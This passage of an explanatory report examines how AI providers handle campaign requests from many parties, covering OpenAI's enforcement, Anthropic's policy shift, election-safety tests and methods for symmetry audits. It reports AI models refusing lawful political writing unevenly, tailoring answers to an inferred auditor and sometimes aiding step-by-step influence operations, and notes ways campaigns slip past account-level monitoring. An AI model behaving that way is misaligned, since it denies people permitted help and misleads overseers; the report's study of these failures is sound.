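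These cases are only partly relevant to the eight parties. Covert foreign operators use false identities and hide their locations, which gives investigators evidence to look for besides the writing. A staff member at the farmers' party uses her own name and has no reason to hide, so the main sign that she has broken the rule may be the large number of emails she asked for.

OpenAI acted against FiscalNote over a press release and against the start-up Delphi over Dean.Bot, a candidate's chatbot, both of which were public. Both companies backed down. Semafor reported that FiscalNote deleted its lines about lobbying, and ThePrint reported that Delphi took the bot down. OpenAI can act quickly when a campaign advertises what it is doing, but a party that quietly writes its emails with AI is harder to detect. Even so, the two candidates who used their subscriptions for advertising declared it in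 public filings, which OpenAI could read as easily as the Post did.

A careful campaign can also keep the evidence out of its account by asking ChatGPT for one good email and producing the fifty versions with ordinary mailing software, or by dividing the work among several volunteers' personal accounts. Account-level enforcement will therefore catch large or careless operations more reliably than small ones. That may be enough if the aim is to prevent campaigns from sending millions of tailored messages, but it won't guarantee that every party obeys the same limit.

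Monitoring also has a drawback. To distinguish a permitted speech from a forbidden mailing, OpenAI may have to examine what a party plans to tell voters, and the company has its own interest in who writes the laws on AI. OpenAI says it monitors with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, and users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake. An appeal helps a party that has lost its account, but it can't show whether OpenAI treated the party's rivals the same way. To show that, OpenAI would have to publish how many campaign accounts it had warned or suspended, by country and party.

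## The case for helping every party on the same terms

A provider could instead help all eight parties with the whole campaign, including the fifty tailored emails and the website chatbot, under the same rules against deceiving voters. It would no longer have to decide when an email becomes scaled messaging, but it would have to judge whether messages are deceptive, using the same standard for the farmers' party as for the Social Democrats.

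### Why help with persuasion at all

Supporters of this approach point out that campaigning is lawful and that elections can't work without it. A voter choosing among eight parties needs each to explain what it would do about housing and why its rivals' plans are worse. If one party argues badly or unfairly, the others can answer it. On this view, persuading a voter does her no harm, even if an AI model drafted the message, and a company that refuses to help interferes with parties' efforts to reach the people they want to represent.

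Deception harms voters, but the number of messages is a poor measure of that harm. One recorded call that gives a single town the wrong polling date can do more damage than 200,000 accurate emails about rent. The provider should therefore write the emails for any party that asks, but refuse to write the call for any of them.

American law supports only part of this argument. The First Amendment stops the government from restricting campaign speech, but it doesn't oblige a private company to help write it, and it may protect a company that refuses. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) argues from two Supreme Court rulings that the government has little power over what chatbots say. One gave video games full First Amendment protection, and the other, *Moody v. NetChoice*, treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression.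 If the same reasoning covers chatbots, Congress would struggle to force OpenAI to write the fifty emails. Parties then couldn't demand equal help, though a provider could still choose to offer it because it's fair.

There is some evidence that refusals limit lawful political speech. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a study in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten commercial models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about the leaders or ruling parties of ten countries. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board sent every request from Australia, where all of this material is legal. It couldn't determine why the models behaved this way, and protest flyers differ somewhat from campaign leaflets. But the result gives supporters of equal help a reason to distrust refusals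 that a company considers merely cautious.

### How Anthropic moved from a ban to equal terms

Anthropic has come closest to adopting this approach. In August 2025 it announced that it would lift its general ban on campaigning because users had complained that the ban blocked legitimate political writing. It still considered the risks to democracy serious, and from September it prohibited political uses only if they were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters.

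This reason is narrower than the free-speech argument. Anthropic could have dealt with most of the complaints by exempting researchers, teachers and students. It also allowed parties to campaign, which suggests it no longer thought ordinary campaigning needed a ban.

The second step came in November 2026, when Anthropic removed its rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo quotes it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications, but this one lets campaigns do something the company used to forbid. The new policy took effect nine days after the US midterms, so no American general election has yet been held under it.

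Anthropic now sets out its election rules under the heading "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". Users may not:

- send voters automated calls or messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin";
- create content that appears "falsely" to come from a real candidate, campaign, election authority or news outlet, or use synthetic media without disclosing it;
- "generate or disseminate false or misleading information in political and electoral contexts";
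- encourage or help anyone to disrupt voting, counting or certification;
- use deception or intimidation to suppress turnout or discourage legitimate political participation.

None of these rules mentions a party, an ideology or a maximum number of messages. A separate section on deceptive campaigns prohibits fake accounts, fake news outlets and hiding who sponsors a message. That covers any party that secretly pays a friendly charity to attack its rival.

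### The farmers' party tries again

The farmers' party would get very different answers to its four requests under Anthropic's rules than under OpenAI's. It could have its stump speech and fundraising email, provided they were accurate. It could also have the fifty versions for different age groups, since Anthropic no longer forbids targeting as such. And it could put a chatbot on its website if the chatbot told voters at the start of each session that they were talking to an AI.

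The party still couldn't use just any data to write the emails, because Anthropic forbids targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their location, online activity or associations. The party could sort its own supporters by age, but it probably couldn't tailor emails using what it had learned by tracking voters online without consent. Anthropic also prohibits spam but doesn't define it, and some voters would call any unsolicited political email spam.

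It's less clear whether the fifty emails need a label. Suppose they go out under the candidate's name, as campaign emails usually do, and don't mention AI. A strict reader would say they conceal their artificial origin. A more lenient one would say that not mentioning something isn't the same as concealing it, and that politicians have long signed letters their staff wrote. Anthropic requires chatbots to identify themselves but has no equally explicit requirement for emails. A party that adds a label to be safe may lose donations to a rival that doesn't, so Anthropic should say which reading it intends.

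The rule against misleading information is harder to apply evenly. If a leaflet claims that rents have doubled when they have risen by 60%, it is false and the model can say so. But if it warns that the Social Democrats "will tax your home" when their plan is a levy on second homes, some readers would call that misleading and others would call it normal campaigning. American law leaves most such claims for rivals and voters to dispute, so Anthropic is holding parties to a stricter standard than the law does. If the model challenges exaggeration more readily from one party, that party gets worse help even though the rule looks the same for everyone.

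Defenders can reply that the model seldom needs to refuse over a claim like this. It can write the leaflet, change "doubled" to "risen by 60%" and explain why. The party loses little and can check the correction against published figures, which it can't do when a model declines a request as too political. This works well for statistics, but for the line about taxing homes, the model would do better to point out the problem and let the party decide, unless the wording would give voters a plainly false belief about the plan.

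Meta's rules for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow a similar principle. The acceptable use policy Meta published with Llama 4 in April 2025 prohibited disinformation, impersonation and fake online engagement, but not campaigning. However, Meta can't monitor a model that a party runs on its own computers, so the limits on deception depend largely on the party's honesty.

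### What 600 prompts can show

Equal help requires a model to do legitimate campaign work and refuse deceptive work. Anthropic reported a test of both in April 2026, using 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and half were legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 made no mistakes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, which equals one mistake.

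Testing both kinds of request together is sensible because a model that refused everything would score only 50%, and so would one that agreed to everything.

The result isn't evidence that the models treat parties equally, because Anthropic didn't publish results by party or say how many of the 300 legitimate prompts asked for campaign content or named a party. The test would be too small even if all 300 were campaign requests divided evenly among eight parties, or about 37 each. A model that refused one party 5% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of refusing none of that party's 37 requests (0.95^37). Anthropic's separate measure of even-handedness doesn't test this either, because it scores responses to prompts that express political views, not to parties' requests for leaflets.

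The models did less well when Anthropic simulated long conversations in which someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, using fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic adds monitoring and further instructions once the models are in use, so the real failure rate may be lower. Still, a persistent party might have got help with deception that an honest rival would not have asked for.

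Anthropic ran these tests while it still banned voter targeting. If any of the harmful prompts asked for targeted messages, the right response may now be to write them rather than refuse. Anthropic would need to rerun the tests under the new policy, ideally with the same request from every party on a real ballot.

Known abuse is rare, at least in the consumer app. In a sample Anthropic published before the midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, while about 0.002% of conversations included requests that broke its election rules, or roughly one violation for every 250 election conversations. A firm that wanted to send a million deceptive texts would probably use the developer interface instead. Still, based on these figures, a broad ban would probably inconvenience many people for each abuser it stopped.

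### Pressure from Washington

The US government has also pressed AI companies to be politically neutral, although neither of its two main efforts deals with campaign requests directly.

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order binds agencies and applies to companies only through their contracts with agencies. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

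The order doesn't require any company to help the farmers' party. It doesn't discourage that help either, because a party that requests a partisan leaflet has asked for the partisan judgments in it. The order may still affect campaigns indirectly, since a company that adjusts a model to win federal contracts may sell much the same model to everyone else.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could reach further with its proposal of 1 July 2026 on companies that steer a model's output in ways customers wouldn't expect. According to the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), such steering may deceive consumers and so break Section 5 of the FTC Act, even when a company does it to comply with a state law. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026)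 reports that the commission approved the proposal 2–0, with Colorado's AI law as a particular target. The commission was acting on a different executive order, number 14365, which directed it to explain how Section 5 applies when state laws lead developers to alter outputs, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

The commission took comments until 31 July. The proposed statement was not binding, and a final version would explain how the commission interprets an existing law rather than create a new one. It could still matter to any company selling AI to Americans, because the commission can bring cases under Section 5.

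Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) summarises the legal test as whether a material claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Openly refusing to write a party's leaflet would probably pass, since the party knows it has no leaflet. A leaflet that omitted the party's asylum pledge would be more of a problem if the company had trained the model to do that and hadn't told anyone. The FTC accepts that a company may avoid liability by being truthful about what its model aims to do. But Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, so a line deep in a usage policy might not be enough. A provider that advertised equal treatment and secretly gave one party worse help would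 risk liability under Section 5 whether or not the FTC adopts the statement.

Many free-speech advocates dislike it when AI models refuse political requests, but free-speech advocates also dislike the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller complains that the FTC hasn't identified any deceived consumers, and Calvert complains that all but one of its examples are hypothetical.

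Their objection is strong in the case of elections. The commission's members are political appointees, and the party that appointed them is also asking AI models for leaflets. If officials could decide that a model's account of housing policy was ideologically distorted, companies would have a reason to be less critical of the governing party's claims. Equal treatment is safer if it is based on published rules and tests that outsiders can repeat.

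### Parties that would weaken democracy

Some critics think it is wrong to treat all eight parties alike if one of them intends to end fair elections. Suppose that party promises to replace independent judges with loyalists and close hostile broadcasters. A provider that polishes that party's leaflets can't excuse itself by saying it did the same for everyone, because the other seven may never get to compete on equal terms again.

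Anthropic's rules would prevent such a party from using Claude to incite hatred, frighten voters away from the polls or disrupt the count. But these rules restrict a party's methods, not its aims. Replacing the judges, as the party promises, is a lawful policy in many countries, and an accurate leaflet supporting it wouldn't break the rules.

Defenders reply that AI companies are badly placed to decide which parties are a danger to democracy. They have their own interests, they know little about most countries' politics, and a party can't challenge their decision in court. Germany leaves the decision to its Constitutional Court. In 2017 the court found that the far-right NPD wanted to abolish the democratic order, but declined to ban it because it had no real chance of succeeding. In 2024 the court excluded the party, by then renamed Die Heimat, from state funding for six years. If judges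 who had heard years of evidence stopped short of a ban, an AI company should hesitate before having its chatbot refuse to help a party.

A provider could help every party that may lawfully run for election, and stop helping a party if an independent court bans it. This is a reasonable rule for Germany, but not for a country where the government disqualifies its strongest opponents. A provider that helped only the parties on the ballot there would help the ruling party and refuse those opponents. To avoid this, the provider has to judge which countries have independent courts. That is itself a political judgment, but the provider can make it before the campaign and publish the list.

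The objection also applies to OpenAI's approach, which still lets an anti-democratic party have speeches and slogans written. Only refusing all campaign requests avoids it completely, but that also denies help to the parties trying to defeat the anti-democratic one. The argument for equal terms is that voters and courts are better judges of such a party than a company is. That will not much reassure people who think voters somewhere have already misjudged one.

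### Suppliers with a side

AI companies and their leaders also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state laws on AI. If one of these groups is attacking a candidate, she has good reason to wonder whether to trust the donor's model with her speech.

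One reply is that suppliers have always had political opinions. The owner of a print shop can donate to one party and still print leaflets for all of them. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action also doesn't show that the company favours Republicans or Democrats, because the group supports candidates from both parties.

The comparison with a printer is limited because a candidate can see at once if her leaflet is smudged, but if a model gives her a slightly weaker argument than it gives her opponent, she has nothing to compare it with. A donor's interest is clearest on AI regulation, whatever party the candidate belongs to. Anthropic has published the method and data behind its general test of political bias, and in April it said that three outside organisations were helping it review how its models handle free expression. It could also ask outsiders to send its models matched requests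 from candidates who support strict AI laws and candidates who oppose them, including those Public First Action has campaigned against, and publish all the answers.

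## What equal treatment means when there are many parties

A symmetry audit sends an AI model matched requests for different parties, or for different sides of an issue, and compares the responses. A provider that promises eight parties the same help needs one, because each party sees only its own leaflet and can't compare it with the others. Audits usually compare two sides. With eight parties, the results have to be read differently, because a model can treat one party very badly and still get a good average.

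### Two prompts and a grader

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit that uses paired prompts, which are two requests identical except for the political side they serve. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.

Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, describe how its researchers built the pairs. The researchers started from 60 broad categories, such as police reform and abortion, and chose 150 topics within them, each with two opposing positions. They tested the positions across nine types of task, such as writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story or finding research that supports a view. This produced 1,350 pairs, mostly about American politics.

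Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the responses, including its own. For even-handedness, it compared the two responses in a pair and decided which was better, or whether they were similarly helpful. It judged arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, and stories on originality and craft. It graded refusals and opposing perspectives one response at a time. A response with caveats could still count as full compliance, so the party's leaflet that came with a paragraph against rent caps would not have been graded as a refusal, but would have scored high for opposing perspectives.

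Anthropic then averages the refusal scores of the two responses in each pair. The average shows how often a model refuses, but not which side it refuses. A model that turned down only Republican requests would get the same refusal score as one that turned down only Democratic requests. The even-handedness grade would detect the imbalance in either model, but the published figure is the share of pairs that the grader called similarly helpful, which doesn't show which side got the less helpful response in the other pairs. An outsider could rerun the test with Anthropic's published prompts and report the results for each side separately.

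Because a model may be biased when it grades itself, Anthropic checked a subsample with other graders. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. These figures make the graders look a little more reliable than they were. Most pairs were even-handed, so two graders who nearly always answered "similar" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 for the two models, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

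According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders sometimes disagreed because GPT-5 passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful but said only that the issue was complex and contested. A party couldn't use that response as a leaflet, so an audit of campaign requests needs a stricter grader.

### Twenty-eight pairs and fifty-six attacks

With *n* parties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight parties. If each party asks for a leaflet about its own merits, the auditor needs only eight leaflets to make all 28 comparisons.

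Attacks require more prompts than supportive requests because each attack involves both a party making it and a party targeted by it. A leaflet for the farmers' party against the Greens is a different request from a leaflet for the Greens against the farmers' party, so with *n* = 8 parties there are *n*(*n* − 1) = 56 attacks to request. Adding one supportive request for each party brings the total to 64 prompts, compared with four in a two-party contest.

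The auditor should also sort the attacks both by the party that asks and by the party under attack. If a model will write anything except criticism of the Greens, sorting by the asking party makes the results look mild, because each of the other seven parties is refused only one of its seven attacks, or 14%. Sorting by target shows that the model refused every attack on the Greens and no others.

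The refusal gap is the refusal rate for the most refused party minus the rate for the least refused party. Averages can hide a large gap. If a model always refuses one party of eight and always helps the rest, its average refusal rate is only 12.5%, which could be mistaken for ordinary caution. The refused party appears in seven of the 28 possible pairs of parties, so the model treats both parties the same in the other 21 and scores 75% for even treatment. Its refusal gap is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

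This dilution gets worse as the number of parties grows. If a model refuses every request from one of *n* parties and none from the others, the average refusal rate is 1/*n* and the share of party pairs treated unequally is 2/*n*. With twenty parties, a model could refuse one of them every time and still treat 90% of pairs equally.

A model can reach a refusal gap of zero by refusing everyone, so an auditor also needs to measure helpfulness. For leaflets, this could be the share of requests that produce a usable text, with every pledge included and no counterarguments that the party didn't ask for. The figure for the worst-served party is the most informative, because a high average could again hide one party's bad treatment.

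| Model's behaviour | Average refusal rate | Refusal gap | Usable leaflets for the worst-served party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses one party of eight | 12.5% | 100 points | 0% |
| Refuses everyone | 100% | 0 points | 0% |
| Refuses each party one time in ten | 10% | 0 points | Up to 90% |

The first and third models have similar averages, but only the third is anywhere near equal treatment.

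### Neutrality by degrees

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) explains why no audit will find a perfectly neutral model. No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because a moderate view is also a political position. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers add biases. And since models generate text partly at random, one that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer. The paper borrows from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees, and proposes eight ways to approximate it.

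The paper rates each technique on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control. Refusal passes on safety, clarity and fairness but fails on utility and control. Similarly, a model that refuses every party has a refusal gap of zero but produces no usable leaflets. The paper also warns that refusing only one side can bias the whole system, even if each refusal contains nothing partisan.

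Another technique, reasonable pluralism, means presenting every reasonable viewpoint. It suits a voter who asks whether rent caps work, but in a party's leaflet it is hedging. Because a good leaflet is bound to be one-sided, an auditor has to judge neutrality across all the leaflets rather than one response at a time.

At that level, Fisher and colleagues distinguish uniform neutrality, where a system responds consistently whoever is asking, from reflective neutrality, where it mirrors the user's own views. Fair campaign help needs some of both, because the content should reflect the party's views while the effort and the rules stay the same for every party.

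Another proposal is a "Political Nutrition Label" that would break down a model's biases by type, with separate versions for different countries and languages. For an eight-party election, the label could show each party's refusal rate and share of usable leaflets, which would be much more useful to the farmers' party than a single political bias score.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Total refusal of one party is easy to spot. Smaller differences are more likely and need far more data. Suppose the model really refuses 4% of the Social Democrats' requests and 10% of the farmers' party's. A standard formula gives the number of prompts per party that an auditor needs to tell the two rates apart:

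*N* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the refusal rates, 0.04 and 0.10. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as the power. The formula gives about 280 prompts per party.

That is enough for one comparison, but eight parties make 28 pairs to compare. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor should expect one or two false alarms even if the model is perfectly fair. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 28. This raises *z*₁ to about 3.12 and the required sample to about 560 prompts per party, or 4,480 in all, for supportive leaflets alone.

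The correction is cautious, and an auditor with a specific suspicion can use fewer prompts. If the farmers' party has already complained, comparing it with each of its seven rivals takes about 445 prompts per party. The auditor has to choose the party before seeing the results, though, because picking the most refused party afterwards means correcting for all 28 comparisons again.

The refusal gap, which is the difference between the highest and lowest of the eight parties' refusal rates, tends to look too big in small samples because chance alone spreads the rates out. If a model refuses every party 5% of the time and the auditor sends 100 prompts for each, the measured gap will average about six points. A newspaper would be wrong to report such a gap as bias.

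The formula also requires the prompts to be independent of one another. Sending one housing request 560 times would measure precisely how the model treats that request, but would show little about how it treats requests on pensions or farm subsidies. An auditor should vary the topics and formats, and use the same set of prompts for every party.

### Same words or real pledges

One way to use the same prompts for every party is a name-swap test, which changes only the party's name in each request. An auditor might ask for a leaflet promising 10,000 new homes and cheaper bus fares, first for the Greens and then for each of the other seven parties. If one party's leaflets are consistently worse over many attempts, the name must be the reason, since nothing else differs.

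The drawback of name-swap tests is that the requests can be unrealistic. If the auditor asks for a Green leaflet in favour of a new motorway, the model may reasonably check whether the party supports one. A fair test must use pledges that any of the eight parties could plausibly make, so it leaves out the policies that most distinguish them.

A programme test uses each party's actual pledges. This is closer to what campaigns ask for, but a gap between the parties' results is harder to explain because the requests differ in subject, tone and length as well as in party name. The auditor should paste the pledges into the prompt. Otherwise, a new party such as BSW may do badly only because the model knows little about it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* doesn't settle whether web search makes up for this missing knowledge, because OpenAI excluded search from its evaluation.

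The difference between the two tests matters most for a party whose programme conflicts with a provider's hate-speech rules. Suppose the eighth party wants to bar a religious minority from social housing, and the provider forbids content that promotes such discrimination. If the model also refuses to write that party's leaflet on bus fares, the name-swap test will show a gap that the hate-speech rule can't justify. The model is reacting to the party's name, and the party has a strong complaint, however unpleasant the rest of its programme is.

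If the gap appears only in the programme test, the pledge itself may be the cause. The auditor can check by asking the model for a Social Democrat leaflet with the same pledge. If the model refuses that too, it is applying the rule evenly, although the rule affects one party much more than the others. If the model writes the leaflet, it is using the rule against one party only, and the name-swap test missed this because its pledges were harmless.

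Even an evenly applied rule should restrict a party no more than necessary. If one of a party's forty pledges breaks the rule, the model should still write a leaflet about the other thirty-nine. Auditors should therefore count refusals by pledge as well as by leaflet, and report the programme gap both with and without the pledges that the provider says it prohibits. No audit can settle whether the rule is too broad, but publishing both figures would show how much of the gap comes from the rule.

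### What the law asks of broadcasters and town halls

Lawmakers have had to define equal treatment for many parties, mainly in rules for broadcasters and public bodies. None of these rules applies to an AI model that writes leaflets, but they are examples of what a provider could mean by equal terms.

Under the U.S. Code's *Candidates for public office* (2002), a broadcaster that lets one legally qualified candidate use its station must "afford equal opportunities" to all the others running for that office. According to a notice from the broadcasting regulator, the FCC (2026), this means comparable time and placement, not identical airtime. The rule applies regardless of a candidate's support, so one polling at 1% has the same claim as the favourite.

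This provision does not require broadcasters to give airtime to any candidate, however, and many have found it easier to exclude them all. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) told the FCC that strict enforcement produced a 16-year gap in televised presidential debates. Congress had suspended the rule so that Kennedy and Nixon could debate in 1960, and the networks held no more debates until the FCC relaxed its interpretation for the 1976 election. The group also noted that more than 60 people had declared for California's 2026 primary for governor, so interviewing one of them could in principle require a station to offer time to dozens of others.

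The Reporters Committee had reason to stress the rule's drawbacks because it wanted the FCC to keep broad exemptions for news programmes, but recent events support its point. In January 2026 the FCC announced that talk shows could no longer assume that their interviews were exempt, and then investigated ABC's *The View*. Tani (2026) reported in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February. If a show books none of the rival candidates, it treats them equally in the same sense as a model that refuses to help any party with its leaflets.

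*Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) criticises how the FCC enforces the rule. The FCC had long read the rule's news exemption broadly, and it changed course only after its chair publicly accused *The View* of favouring Democrats. The FCC's notice deals with television and doesn't give talk radio the same attention. An AI company could make the same mistake if it checked one party's requests more closely than another's.

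American broadcasters may not censor what a candidate says in time given under the equal-time rule. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled on a libel suit against a station that had aired a speech by A. C. Townley, a Senate candidate in North Dakota in 1956 (opinion on Justia). The Court held that the station was not allowed to cut the speech and so was not liable for it. A provider that followed this standard would have to write the eighth party's discriminatory pledge.

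German law allows more discretion. Under Section 5 of the Political Parties Act (English text in Leiden University's *Germany*, 2004), a public authority that provides facilities or services to one party must treat all parties equally. But it may adjust how much it provides to each party's importance, judged mainly by past election results, as long as each party gets the minimum it needs. A party with a parliamentary group in the Bundestag must get at least half as much as any other party.

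TU Dresden's *Wahlwerbung*, a law-school exercise on campaign advertising, treats airtime as one of these services and calls the principle graded equality of opportunity. If the largest party gets eight minutes, every party with a group in the Bundestag must get at least four. BSW, which won no seats in 2025, could get less. The duty to treat parties equally also applies to town halls. *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung* (Bäcker 2021) reviews case law requiring a municipality that lets outsiders use its halls to treat all parties equally, including the AfD.

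According to the translation by the Bundeswahlleiter, Germany's federal returning officer, the Act also limits equal treatment during an election campaign to parties that have nominated candidates. It lets authorities set preconditions, as long as all parties have to meet them. A hate-speech rule for AI models could work the same way, and the test with the Social Democrats' name would show whether the provider applied it to all parties.

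Britain's broadcasting regulator, Ofcom, asks broadcasters to give parties "due weight" in election coverage. Broadcasters decide how much coverage each party deserves by considering its past results, its current support or both, and must also consider parties with significant views and perspectives. This approach helps a party that has risen quickly in the polls more than the German rule does. It also leaves more to the broadcaster's judgment, so an outsider can't calculate how much coverage a party should have received.

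Grading makes sense for airtime because an evening has only so many minutes. But a model can write another leaflet for BSW with very little computation and without taking anything from the Social Democrats, so past results give no good reason to write BSW a worse one. The American principle of equal opportunity fits campaign requests better, together with the German idea of common preconditions and a duty to help that the American rule lacks. Due weight is suited to cases such as a voter asking for a short overview of the parties' housing policies, where space is limited and the model has to decide how much each party gets.

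### When the model guesses who is asking

An audit is useful only if the model treats a real campaign the same way it treats the auditor. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found that this assumption can be badly wrong for political opinions. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models questions from three political questionnaires, changing only what the asker said about themselves, and collected 30,990 responses.

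When the asker gave no introduction, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the asker began "As a conservative Republican", that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised the share by 10 to 17 points. On the study's main measure, which compares whole distributions of answers, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

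Models already close to Democrats had little room to move further, which explains part of the difference. But Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models seemed to make assumptions about who was asking. When asked who was probably behind the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of their answers. When asked which option that person wanted to hear, they chose the one Democrats prefer 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that what a model reports about its own reasoning may not be what drives its answers. The phrase "As a conservative Republican" may also work partly as an instruction to answer like one.

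The study used multiple-choice questions about opinions, so its numbers don't carry over to campaign requests. A request for a farmers' party leaflet already specifies which side to take, and a model that adapts to its user might serve each party fairly well. A test of this risks looking like an audit, because eight requests that differ only in the party's name resemble a questionnaire more than messages from a press officer. Explicitly telling the models that an AI audit researcher was asking changed their answers by no more than five points. That could mean that being audited doesn't affect the models' answers, or that the standard prompt already looked like an audit.

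Törnberg and Schimmel recommend varying the asker's identity and reporting how the results change. For the eight parties, one version of a request could come from a party employee, another from a freelance copywriter, and a third from someone who gives no introduction. Spreading these versions evenly over the 560 prompts per party would not make the audit larger, though measuring the gap for each kind of asker separately would take more prompts. If a party gets good leaflets when its own staff ask but poor ones when a copywriter does, a single refusal rate would not show the difference.

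### When the model changes during the campaign

A model can also change between an audit and polling day. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built to track such changes. About every two weeks, it asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and records which pages they refuse to repeat. It uses fixed versions of the pages, so edits to Wikipedia can't change the results.

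Overall refusal rates were low, between 1.2% and 3.9%, but the rates on some topics changed suddenly and without announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from 0% to 20%. Each topic has only about ten pages, so a few refusals can change the percentage a lot. The rise on abortion came from two pages.

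Dai and colleagues then sent some of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. A single attempt can therefore miss a refusal that most users would get. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but could only guess at the reason.

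The stated reason for a refusal can also mislead an auditor. In AI Watchman's first round, the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals was the length of the text, yet the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. In a programme test, a refusal caused by the length of a party's manifesto might look like political bias, or length might be the stated reason for a refusal that has another cause. Giving the model excerpts of equal length from each party would remove most of this doubt.

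The timing problem applies to any audit, even though repeating a Wikipedia page is a much simpler task than writing a leaflet and OpenAI has since released newer models. One round of AI Watchman's queries takes about ten days. If an auditor tested the Greens at the start of such a round and the farmers' party at the end, a change to the model in between would look like bias against one of them. The auditor should send all eight parties' requests in random order and repeat the whole set during the campaign, especially after the provider releases a new model or when a party's main issue dominates the news.

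## Do refusals fall evenly on parties?

In 2024, the AI models that refused political requests tended to refuse more often when the request served the right. The leading models of 2026 refuse much less, and most treat the American left and right about equally. Nearly all the tests use American left-right pairs or policy issues rather than requests from parties, so it is less clear whether the models would treat eight parties equally.

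### Older models refused the right more often

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested whether 13 models would help run a disinformation campaign in Britain. Their 2,200 prompts, called DisElect, asked for news articles, fake social media accounts, posts and replies. Half the prompts dealt with false voting information, such as a wrong polling date, and half with invented claims about 50 real MPs, such as an arrest for drug possession. Most prompts told the model to write as a left-wing or right-wing resident.

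Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the prompts in either half. All three refused right-wing personas more often than left-wing ones. They were also more likely to refuse a false claim about a Labour MP than a Conservative one, and about a woman than a man. False claims about Labour women were refused most often, and those about Conservative men least often.

The models gave right-wing speakers less help and were less likely to attack Labour politicians, so both party differences worked against the right. But a model should refuse most of these requests whichever party they help, so the test shows more about which MPs the models protected from smears than about which party could get an honest leaflet. It also covered only 20 MPs from each of the two main parties, so a few well-known names could have influenced the result.

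An American study came closer to campaign work. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 18 models what Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's policies were on 45 topics, what good each policy did and what harm it did. They asked every question ten times, which gave 48,600 responses.

| Question about the candidate's policies | Refused for Biden | Refused for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| What they are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
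| Their positive effects | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Their negative effects | 35.6% | 16.9% |

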